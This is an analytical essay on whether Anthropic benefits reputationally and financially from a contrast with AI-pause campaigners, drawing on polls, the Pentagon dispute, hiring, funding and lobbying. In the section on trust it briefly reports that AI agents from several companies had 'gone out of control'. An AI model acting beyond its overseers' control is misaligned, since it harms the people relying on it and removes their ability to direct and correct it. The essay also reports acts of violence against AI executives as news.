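Frazier's article also bears on the third claim, that the company benefits and moderate campaigners do not. He used Amodei's words to make ordinary regulation look extreme while treating Amodei as a voice of reason. It is only one article, but it shows how moderate campaigners could lose from a contrast that favours the company. Amodei's choice of words cannot show whether Anthropic gains staff, money or influence, or whether those gains outweigh the harm its opponents do to it, because that depends on what people and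 companies do.

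## Asking which audiences see the company as moderate

Amodei's "middle way" is in the middle only for people who put the extremes where he does, and many people don't. The Trump administration has treated Anthropic itself as radical. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a demand to slow it down may not strike them as extreme. People who worry about catastrophe disagree about whether Anthropic is the best or the worst developer.

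### The administration and its allies

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulators, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that suited it. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said that the company and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas.

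Sacks had left the post by August 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the charge on the podcast he co-hosts. He did so after another investor, Gavin Baker, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this vision "hubristic".

Sacks accuses Anthropic of both "fear-mongering" and "regulatory capture." The first accusation groups the company with the rejectionists, which is an association effect. The second separates it from them, since PauseAI has no product to protect from competitors. Someone who believes Sacks will think the company alarmist, cynical, or both, but not moderate.

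Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and in late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow broader military use of Claude. Anthropic still refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, but said that in "a narrow set of cases" AI could undermine democratic values. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no interest in either use. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which allows the department to bar Claude from defence work.

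OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI said it had obtained the safeguards that Anthropic had failed to get. The administration now saw Anthropic as the radical and OpenAI as the moderate. This looks like a positive radical flank effect for OpenAI, although the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude and might have chosen OpenAI even without the contrast with Anthropic.

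Federal courts disagreed about which side had been unreasonable. In August a judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington, considering a different rule that the Pentagon had also used, upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supports a rehearing and warns that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026,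 *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

Not everyone who wants less government shares Sacks's view. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "applaudable" for a company to stand up to the government over its ethics and its business choices.

### What the dispute did for Claude

The Pentagon's attack on Anthropic brought the company customers. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude topped US app downloads the day after Anthropic lost its contract. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads* collects figures from Sensor Tower, Similarweb and Pulsar, which track apps and online discussion.

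| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's rank among free US iPhone apps | 131st on 30 January; top 20 for most of February | 1st on the weekend of 28 February |
| Claude's daily downloads | About 110,000 on 28 February | 185,510 on 1 March |
| ChatGPT's daily downloads | About 301,000 on 28 February | 312,210 on 1 March |
| Positive sentiment about Anthropic (out of 100) | 61.2 before the OpenAI deal | 63.9 after it |
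| Positive sentiment about OpenAI (out of 100) | 55.5 before the deal | 49.3 after it |

Anthropic's lead in positive sentiment grew by 8.9 points, 6.2 of which came from OpenAI's fall. Many people seem to have been angry with OpenAI rather than newly impressed by Anthropic. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent, and its one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775 percent in a day. These percentages may exaggerate the reaction, because few people delete an app or write a one-star review on an ordinary day.

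Claude's share of the US market for chatbot apps rose from 1.5 percent in August 2025 to 4 percent in February 2026, and nearly all of that growth came before the dispute became public. KQ2 mentions two other reasons for the attention: product updates that alarmed investors in software companies, and a Super Bowl advertisement in early February that mocked OpenAI.

It is also unclear how much of the gain lasted. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, surveyed American adults three times with the pollster Ipsos. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0 percent in early March, 4.4 percent in mid-March and 4.3 percent in early April. The upward trend is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant after correcting for testing ten AI services at once. The first survey also took place after the dispute, so there is no earlier baseline. Epoch AI warns against attributing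 the rise to any particular event. In a ranking by YouGov (2026), 6.1 percent of recent users of generative AI preferred Claude, compared with 33.7 percent for ChatGPT.

### Why this gain did not come from the rejectionists

If PauseAI and Stop AI had never existed, Hegseth could still have set his deadline, Anthropic refused, and OpenAI taken the contract. The customers who switched were comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and the Pentagon, which they could do without having heard of anyone who wants to halt AI.

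The company also did the opposite of what the contrast argument describes. In February it gained by refusing to compromise, though the refusal lost it a large contract.

Rejectionists may have helped indirectly, if their warnings made people more suspicious of AI in general. But Americans had other reasons to side with Anthropic on these two uses, which didn't depend on hearing warnings about extinction. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent of them said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and 70 percent said that monitoring Americans with AI without a warrant violates the Constitution.

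A better test would apply the same measures to a protest. If rejectionists make Anthropic look good, its sentiment score should rise relative to OpenAI's in the days after a hunger strike or blockade at its offices. Data like Pulsar's could show this, as long as the company was not in the news for another reason that week.

The February surge also shows that most customers follow little of what a company does. Digiday points out that Anthropic dropped its firm pledge to pause training the same week it refused the Pentagon. The public mostly saw the refusal, while rejectionists had reason to think the loosened pledge confirmed their complaint.

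### How voters took sides

In Morning Consult's poll, 56 percent of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those who knew of it, 50 percent said penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35 percent said it was necessary for national security. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 47 percent of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31 percent with Hegseth.

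Opinion split sharply by party. Democrats favoured Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 percent to 4, and independents did so by 60 to 17, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62 to 14. Several Trump voters argued that a business that accepts a government contract should not dictate terms, and one compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids customers to eat with their right hand. These voters thought Anthropic had overstepped its role as a supplier, and their objection had little to do with its views on catastrophic risk. The Republicans who explained their choice did not usually call the company alarmist.

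The wording of the poll questions may have helped Anthropic. Change Research told voters that the company's rules were there "to prevent misuse". Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) reports that people across party lines praised the refusal, but respondents had just been told in the question that the government "blacklisted" Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

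Polls get different results when they ask about the company in general. Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll rank the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America. In May, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans' and Democrats' scores differed by only one point for Anthropic, compared with 12 points for OpenAI. So Republicans could side with Hegseth over a contract and still rate Anthropic about as highly as Democrats did.

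The Harris Poll (2026) attributes Democrats' growing distrust of AI companies largely to fears about jobs and concentrated power, and Republicans' trust partly to the administration's enthusiasm for the technology. By quarrelling with the administration, Anthropic may have avoided being identified with either party. It would then have benefited, again, from a contrast with someone other than the rejectionists.

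### A public that wants AI to slow down

The general public may not regard a demand to slow AI as radical. In October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), found that more than half thought slowing its development would be good. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

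A halt is a bigger demand than a slowdown, and these answers do not show how many people would support one. Opinion of AI is also more favourable than the figures suggest. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46 percent viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably in early October, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. More people use AI every week than view it favourably. Someone who uses a chatbot at work might want the next model delayed but still be put off by a campaign that seems to threaten the current one.

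These polls are consistent with two reactions to PauseAI. People who already want AI to slow down might see a pause as a stronger version of their own opinion, and Anthropic would then gain little from the contrast. Or they might see a pause as an attack on a useful technology, and find Amodei's "pacing" attractive because it offers delay without a halt. Pollsters would have to ask about the rejectionists by name to distinguish these reactions.

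A poll on whether people see the company as moderate should first ask whether they have heard of it and of the campaigners. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51 percent had heard of Claude, so about half of adults could not have compared Claude's maker with anyone. PauseAI and Stop AI are probably less familiar still. Some respondents will claim to recognise any name, so a survey of voters described by Caltech included a fictional company in a list with ten real ones. A poll about AI campaigners could include an invented protest group for the same reason.

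### Do people trust Anthropic more than its rivals?

The Harris ranking suggests that they do, but a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab suggests the opposite. The pollsters asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35 percent, followed by Sam Altman with 31. Amodei came seventh with 24 percent, ahead of only the two leaders of Palantir, a company that supplies data systems to the military and immigration authorities.

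The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four respondents distrust Amodei. Since 24 percent trusted him, almost nobody can have answered "don't know", so people who had never heard of him may have been counted as distrusting him. Obscurity probably isn't the whole explanation, though, since Nadella is not very famous and Mark Zuckerberg, who is, scored 29 percent.

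The two results are not directly comparable. Harris asked about companies, while CNBC asked about their chiefs, and young people may differ from older ones. The Harris results came out in May, when the Pentagon dispute was fresh, and the CNBC results came out in August, after AI agents from several companies, including Anthropic, had gone out of control. Amodei described the industry's problem as "fundamentally a crisis of trust", which he traced to decades of scepticism about large institutions.

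Verasight's survey suggests that people can like a company's stance without trusting its judgement. When asked who should determine whether a model is safe, 30 percent of respondents chose the US government, 14 percent chose Anthropic and 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation. The public also shares some of Sacks's suspicion, with 43 percent saying AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves and 9 percent saying they did so mainly to protect the public.

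Yet 89 percent of the same people wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, and 81 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block dangerous ones. The question offered no neutral answer, which inflates both figures, but both would very likely still be majorities if it had. Many Americans seem to want the kind of rules that Anthropic proposes but doubt the motives of companies that propose them.

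That gives moderate campaigners an opportunity, because they have no product to sell. In the Morning Consult poll, an independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted authority on AI decisions, though only 22 percent chose it, compared with 14 percent each for AI companies and the military. If the public favours anyone for the middle position, it is somebody independent rather than a cautious company.

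### People who worry about AI risk

Researchers, campaigners and donors who worry about AI catastrophe are a much smaller audience, but they are the most likely to compare Anthropic with rejectionists because they know both. Mikhail Samin has observed that some trust Anthropic enough to work there but refuse to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Others agree with Holly Elmore that Anthropic is especially harmful because its good reputation protects the whole industry.

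People who think like Elmore consider Anthropic worse for having a moderate image, so a hunger strike that improved that image would increase their objection. People who trust Anthropic usually cite its rivals or its research, and a blockade by Stop AI changes neither.

This audience also accepts more radical opinions as respectable than officials in Washington do. Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. A donor who sees an established organisation backing PauseAI may regard PauseAI as a legitimate part of the field and call only Stop AI "extreme".

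The people most open to a contrast effect are probably newcomers, such as students who have just discovered AI risk and have not yet chosen between a company, a policy group and a protest. Nobody seems to have surveyed them about this. The evidence comes mainly from essays, forum posts and resignations by people with unusually strong opinions.

### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence can quickly change an audience's view of a movement, even when nobody in the movement took part. A 20-year-old man is accused of trying to firebomb Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026, then going to OpenAI's headquarters, trying to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatening to burn the building down. He was reportedly carrying a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

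People also blamed the groups where he had posted. PauseAI said he had written 34 messages on its public server in two years and that none explicitly called for violence. In one, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members feared being linked to the attack. She thought the attack made the group's nonviolent work more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

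Nirit Weiss-Blatt also blamed people who had no contact with the suspect. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky and asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. If talk of extinction is to blame, MIRI's books are as dangerous as Stop AI's blockades, and warnings from company chiefs could be dangerous too.

Nobody in Goldman's article connects Anthropic with the violence, and the company appears only as the site of Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike. The article came out five days after the attack, and critics may have gone further since. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier, so a politician who wanted to make the connection could have drawn on an existing accusation.

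Mauro Lubrano advises engaging with groups like PauseAI and Stop AI, because people whose concerns go unheard become more resentful. People also have grievances besides extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

The attack probably did not make Anthropic look moderate. The victim was the head of OpenAI, its main rival, so any sympathy would have gone first to OpenAI. In the French climate experiment, extreme tactics brought moderates no detectable benefit and reduced support for the movement's policies. Six months after the firebombing, most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast, but we would need to compare this with answers to the same question from before April to know whether the attack reduced support for the cause.

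The last column of the table rates the evidence about how each audience sees these actors. It does not rate the evidence that the rejectionists caused those views, which is weaker in every row.

| Audience | Who looks extreme | Who looks moderate | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration and its allies | Anthropic | OpenAI and other developers that accept the government's terms | Strong on what officials said and did; little on their private views |
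| Republican voters | Anthropic, in the Pentagon dispute | Hegseth | Fair; one poll on the dispute, while the Harris ranking suggests they think well of the company otherwise |
| Consumers who switched to Claude | The Pentagon and OpenAI | Anthropic | Good on the brief surge in downloads; weak on motives |
| General public | Perhaps the companies, for moving too fast; views of rejectionists are unknown | Independent bodies, more than any company | Good on the pace of AI; conflicting on trust in Anthropic |
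| Worried people who favour safeguards | Careless developers and, for some, Stop AI | Anthropic or moderate campaigners | Weak; mostly essays and forum posts |
| Rejectionists | Every frontier developer, including Anthropic | People who would stop | Strong on what the leaders say; weak on ordinary supporters |
| People who blame AI warnings for the April attack | PauseAI, Stop AI and Yudkowsky | Unknown | Very weak; a few quotations in the press |

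## Tracing reputation into staff, money and political influence

A good reputation helps Anthropic only if people act on it, by working for the company, investing in it or backing the laws it wants. They may do so because Claude is a good product, because Anthropic seems more careful than OpenAI, or because it contrasts with the rejectionists.

### Where researchers go

Anthropic has done better than its rivals in the competition for AI researchers. According to Fortune (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a later study in which the British firm Zeki Data used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The first row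 of the table comes from SignalFire and the others from Zeki.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still there two years after joining | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Arrivals for each departure (2025; DeepMind, third quarter of 2026) | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 | 3 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | 152% | 97% | 27% | Not given |
| Share of recent DeepMind leavers who went there | 25% | 14% | – | 21% |

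The number of arrivals per departure makes fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff than they are, because most of their recruits fill new posts. The growth rates can be used to correct roughly for this. With Anthropic's growth of 152 percent and 22 arrivals per departure, a company that starts the year with 100 researchers would lose about 7 of them (152 ÷ 21). With OpenAI's growth of 97 percent and 5.7 arrivals per departure, it would lose about 21 (97 ÷ 4.7). If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and still lost 21, it would have had about 8 arrivals per departure, far fewer than Anthropic's 22. The growth rates and the ratios cover different periods, but people do seem less likely to leave Anthropic.

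Their reasons are less clear. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Safety was not among the reasons they gave. Meta has no special reputation for caution, yet it attracted nearly as many people from DeepMind as Anthropic did. OpenAI could also offer shares before a listing but attracted far fewer, so something besides the shares must have drawn people to Anthropic. That could have been its caution, its models or its larger number of vacancies.

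TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that SignalFire itself expected some of the movement because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". TechRepublic also notes that Amodei refused to match the enormous salaries Meta was offering, which suggests that people stayed for something besides pay. But they also held shares, and *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the stock-market listing made hundreds of them millionaires.

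Amodei clearly believes that the company's conduct helps it recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose to go elsewhere. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said. This applies the race to the top to hiring, and it relies on recruits comparing employers.

Rejectionists can't have caused all of Anthropic's hiring success. The 80 percent figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, before PauseAI existed. Hunger strikes and blockades could have influenced later recruits, but neither SignalFire nor Zeki asked people why they moved. No hiring data isolates the effect of Anthropic's reputation, let alone of its contrast with protesters.

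### Carlsmith's reasons

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy and led its research on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. His public essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains at length how he decided to work for a company that builds AI despite his fears about it.

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence yet. But Anthropic's reputation made a difference to him. He was more comfortable joining it than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he preferred its attitude to safety.

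Carlsmith also considered the view that people who want to restrain AI should work outside the companies. He agreed that restraint was extremely important, but argued that somebody has to use the time it provides to learn how to make AI safe. He added that companies can promote restraint themselves by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He supports a well-designed version of the halt that campaigners want, and his argument does not depend on finding them unreasonable.

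Holly Elmore replied to Carlsmith with one word, "Sellout", and called his explanation "grade A cope". On the Effective Altruism Forum, another critic said that Carlsmith was using convoluted reasoning to justify the job and should work towards an international treaty instead. By the critic's count, 16 readers disagreed with this comment and 3 agreed. If harsh criticism made Carlsmith look reasonable by contrast, readers should have warmed to his essay, but 6 disagreed with it and only 3 agreed. These numbers are tiny, and the voters were probably not all the same people, but they illustrate how an audience can reject a radical critic without siding with the person under attack.

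Carlsmith's essay also supports part of the case about entrenchment. He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI risk. They may come to think alike, become reluctant to criticise the company, and leave governments and non-profits short of expertise. He joined anyway because he thought he could do his particular work better there.

### People who left

According to CTV News, Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. His move fits Mikhail Samin's claim that Anthropic's good reputation attracts people who make its models more capable, as well as people who make them safer.

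Coxon resigned in September 2026 after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares. It also reports that more than 115 million people had viewed his announcement, though that figure counts views, so the number of people is lower. Still, few critics of Anthropic have reached a larger audience. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so.

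*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation statement. In it, he faults many people at OpenAI for not grasping how much was at stake. He says people at Anthropic did grasp it, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. If he is right, Anthropic's staff keep racing partly because they are confident in their own caution.

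Some colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. An employer with many such people benefits from their skill but also has to accept what they say in public.

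Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* two weeks after leaving the team (Benton, 2026). He was moving to METR to show that outsiders can check what the companies do. He said competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and he did not single out Anthropic. His move took expertise from Anthropic to an independent evaluator, the opposite of what the fourth claim predicts.

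In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked others to follow. The essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, including better information and more resources than anyone outside. But Bengio thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. Those who leave could go to LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build safe AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio therefore has an interest in their leaving, but having somewhere to go also makes his request easier to accept than a request simply to quit.

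Two or three departures are few for a company whose research staff more than doubles each year. Zeki compiled its data in August, so the data cannot show whether Coxon and Bengio persuaded anyone. The most useful figure would be the monthly share of candidates who turn down Anthropic's offers, along with their reasons. The company could easily collect this information, but outsiders cannot see it.

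### The first investors

Anthropic's reputation explains its early funding better than its later funding. The company raised $124 million in 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested. Most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022 came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. FTX collapsed in fraud later that year.

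Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until 2023, so product quality cannot explain these investments. The founders had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-3, and that strong technical record would have attracted some investors whatever the founders said about safety. But so many of the investors were donors to AI safety that the founders' intentions seem to have mattered as well.

Samin says some of these investors expected more restraint than they got. Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier. Some employees have said that holding back was a general aim at the time and never an explicit commitment.

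Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith thought it plausible that the impression of restraint had improved the company's standing with investors and safety researchers. He also thought the restraint had been genuine, since Anthropic had made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier. He saw a difference between breaking a promise and benefiting from a sincere intention that later changes, though this may not reassure investors who relied on the intention.

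Rejectionists had almost no effect on this funding, because both rounds closed before PauseAI and Stop AI existed and before MIRI began campaigning for a halt. The investors were comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and DeepMind.

### The listing and the donations

Later investors had a product to judge. Amazon alone had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Before Anthropic went public, Nolan reported that it might seek a valuation close to $2 trillion. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a $1 trillion public company.

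OpenAI has a weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic, but it was reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion in its own listing. A company evidently does not need a reputation for caution to attract that kind of money. Caution may still raise Anthropic's value, because a bank that trusts Claude not to misbehave will pay for it. Reputation and product quality are hard to separate here, since reliability is part of what the bank is buying.

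The protest on the first day of trading cannot be used to test for a contrast either, because the shares had no earlier market price to compare with that day's.

The new wealth will also reach organisations outside the company. Amodei wrote in January that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had promised to match their donations. Many of these people care about AI risk, so some of the money will probably go to groups that test AI models, propose regulations or criticise developers.

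That could make moderate campaigners much stronger. It could also make them hesitate to criticise the company, even if nobody threatens them, because their donors work there and a fall in its share price would shrink the donations. A charity can estimate its exposure by calculating how much of next year's budget it would lose if every donor with Anthropic shares stopped giving. Carlsmith has applied a similar test to himself, and intends to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

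A radical flank effect might be easiest to find in donations, because Herbert Haines used the same kind of evidence for the civil rights movement. If employees who walk past a hunger striker respond by giving more to moderate groups, the rejectionists are helping those groups raise money that came from Anthropic. If the employees instead avoid any group that sounds like the striker, the company's wealth is affecting which of its critics survive. No public record shows how much its employees have given to each group, so both possibilities are guesses.

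### State laws

Anthropic has supported AI regulation more often than its main competitors, but it has also asked for weaker versions. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. In 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to drop a planned new agency and to penalise companies mainly after harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

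A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian bill, while technology trade groups were lobbying against it. The law, which Newsom signed, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic already published a framework, so complying required less new work from it than from a company without one. A self-regulating firm would be expected to want such a law, and the endorsement is also consistent with sincere concern.

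Anthropic had more trouble with New York's RAISE Act. After legislators passed the bill in June 2025, Jack Clark warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train models, and Samin calls Clark's claim plainly false. Anthropic welcomed the version the governor signed in December, which was closer to California's law.

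Samin thinks this record shows a pattern of Anthropic trying to weaken or kill strong rules while keeping its image as a supporter of regulation. He thinks that on SB 1047 it also served the interests of its investor Amazon. A kinder reading is that Anthropic wanted laws that could pass and that companies could follow. Both readings fit SB 53, but the kinder one fits SB 1047 less well, because Anthropic's amendments removed powers that would have let the state act before a disaster.

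In these disputes, Anthropic looked cooperative mainly because other companies and their trade groups were objecting, and legislators could make that comparison without Stop AI. Nobody appears to have checked whether lawmakers also compare Anthropic with groups that demand a halt. A researcher could do this by searching committee hearings and interviews for lawmakers who cite those demands when they explain why they prefer Anthropic's proposals.

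### Political money and the leaked bill

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group's main opponent, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Such money comes from sales and investment, so reputation explains it only indirectly. Reputation may explain more of Anthropic's support among its competitors' employees. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers sided politically with a direct competitor. These workers know a great deal about AI, but they were choosing between two companies' politics and had no rejectionist option.

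The Pentagon dispute showed the limits of Anthropic's influence in Washington, but the company has enough access to Congress to circulate its own legislation. Politico published a confidential draft on 16 October 2026.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let evaluators test AI models without a licence. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the company said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

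The part about courts is harder to explain as imprecise wording. In June Amodei had asked for regulation like that for aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before its planes can carry passengers, whereas under the draft the government would have to prove that the danger was real and imminent. Anthropic may have thought that Congress would accept nothing stronger, but a stronger bill already existed. A confidential draft is also better evidence than an essay of what a company will settle for.

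The leak also shows what can happen when someone else has already proposed a middle position. The draft looks like a serious compromise next to a global halt, but safety advocates compared it with the main bill, which made it look like an attempt to get away with less. Any benefit the company might have gained from the contrast with rejectionists depended on people not having the main bill in mind.

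### Whether the influence is the purpose

Anthropic's defenders see benefits in its growing power. They argue that a careful company can show which safeguards are practical and warn governments with an authority that campaigners lack. Carlsmith gives similar reasons for thinking that Anthropic does more good than harm, although he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, and he adds that anyone imagining this should also consider what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead.

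Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". At OpenAI they built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published research that showed competitors how much they could gain from larger models. They then started Anthropic, another competitor, and the safety community supplied it with engineers and investors. The founders thought that someone else would soon have built such models anyway. Ellen doubts this, because Google held back until ChatGPT alarmed it. He admits that he is presenting one side of the case, and his argument is stronger on the founders' years at OpenAI than on what Anthropic has done since.

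Samin worries more about whether the company will stay careful. He quotes a 2025 message to staff in which Amodei admitted that investors from the Gulf states could gain some "soft power" over the company, because it might want more of their money later. Amodei thought Anthropic could resist that influence, but Samin doubts it and points to Amazon. He asks employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, so that they cannot keep adjusting their standards as the company changes.

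Much of this disagreement is about whether Anthropic will use its influence when doing so hurts its business. Carlsmith himself distrusts hopeful stories in which the company does the right thing even though it cripples the business. Losing the Pentagon contract was a real sacrifice, but far from crippling for a company of Anthropic's size. The leaked bill counts against Anthropic, because a stronger draft would have done the company little harm when Congress had not yet voted.

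Staff and money have nevertheless made the company harder to restrain. It employs many of the people best able to criticise it, money from its shares may soon fund some of the others, and thousands of investors now want it to grow. Employees who speak out make it easier to restrain, because the company cannot easily dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Ellen and Samin both trace the company's power to the trust that the safety community placed in Anthropic's founders. Most of that trust came before anyone had protested outside its offices.

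## Checking whether opposition changes what the company does

Anthropic's gains in staff, money and influence would matter less if its opponents were also forcing it to be more careful. In February 2026 the company gave up its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models, even if no other developer stopped. In November it delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Protesters had gathered outside its headquarters several times in between, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the delay.

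### How to trace a cause

Nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical company that had no protesters. Political scientists who study single cases use a method called process tracing. They put the events in order, list the possible causes and look for the evidence that each cause would have left.

Some evidence can rule out a cause. If managers decided on a delay in October, a protest in November did not persuade them. Methodologists call this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain possible. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very hard to explain in any other way, such as minutes of a meeting at which managers agreed to delay a model because of a hunger strike. No such minutes appear to be public, so outsiders have to work from dates, wording and what employees tell reporters.

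Three questions help assess each step that the company or its staff took in 2026: did it require a significant sacrifice, did it match something rejectionists had demanded, and does anything else explain it better? A step that required little sacrifice does not count as constraint, whoever inspired it. A match with a demand is only a clue, since two people watching the same technology can reach the same conclusion independently.

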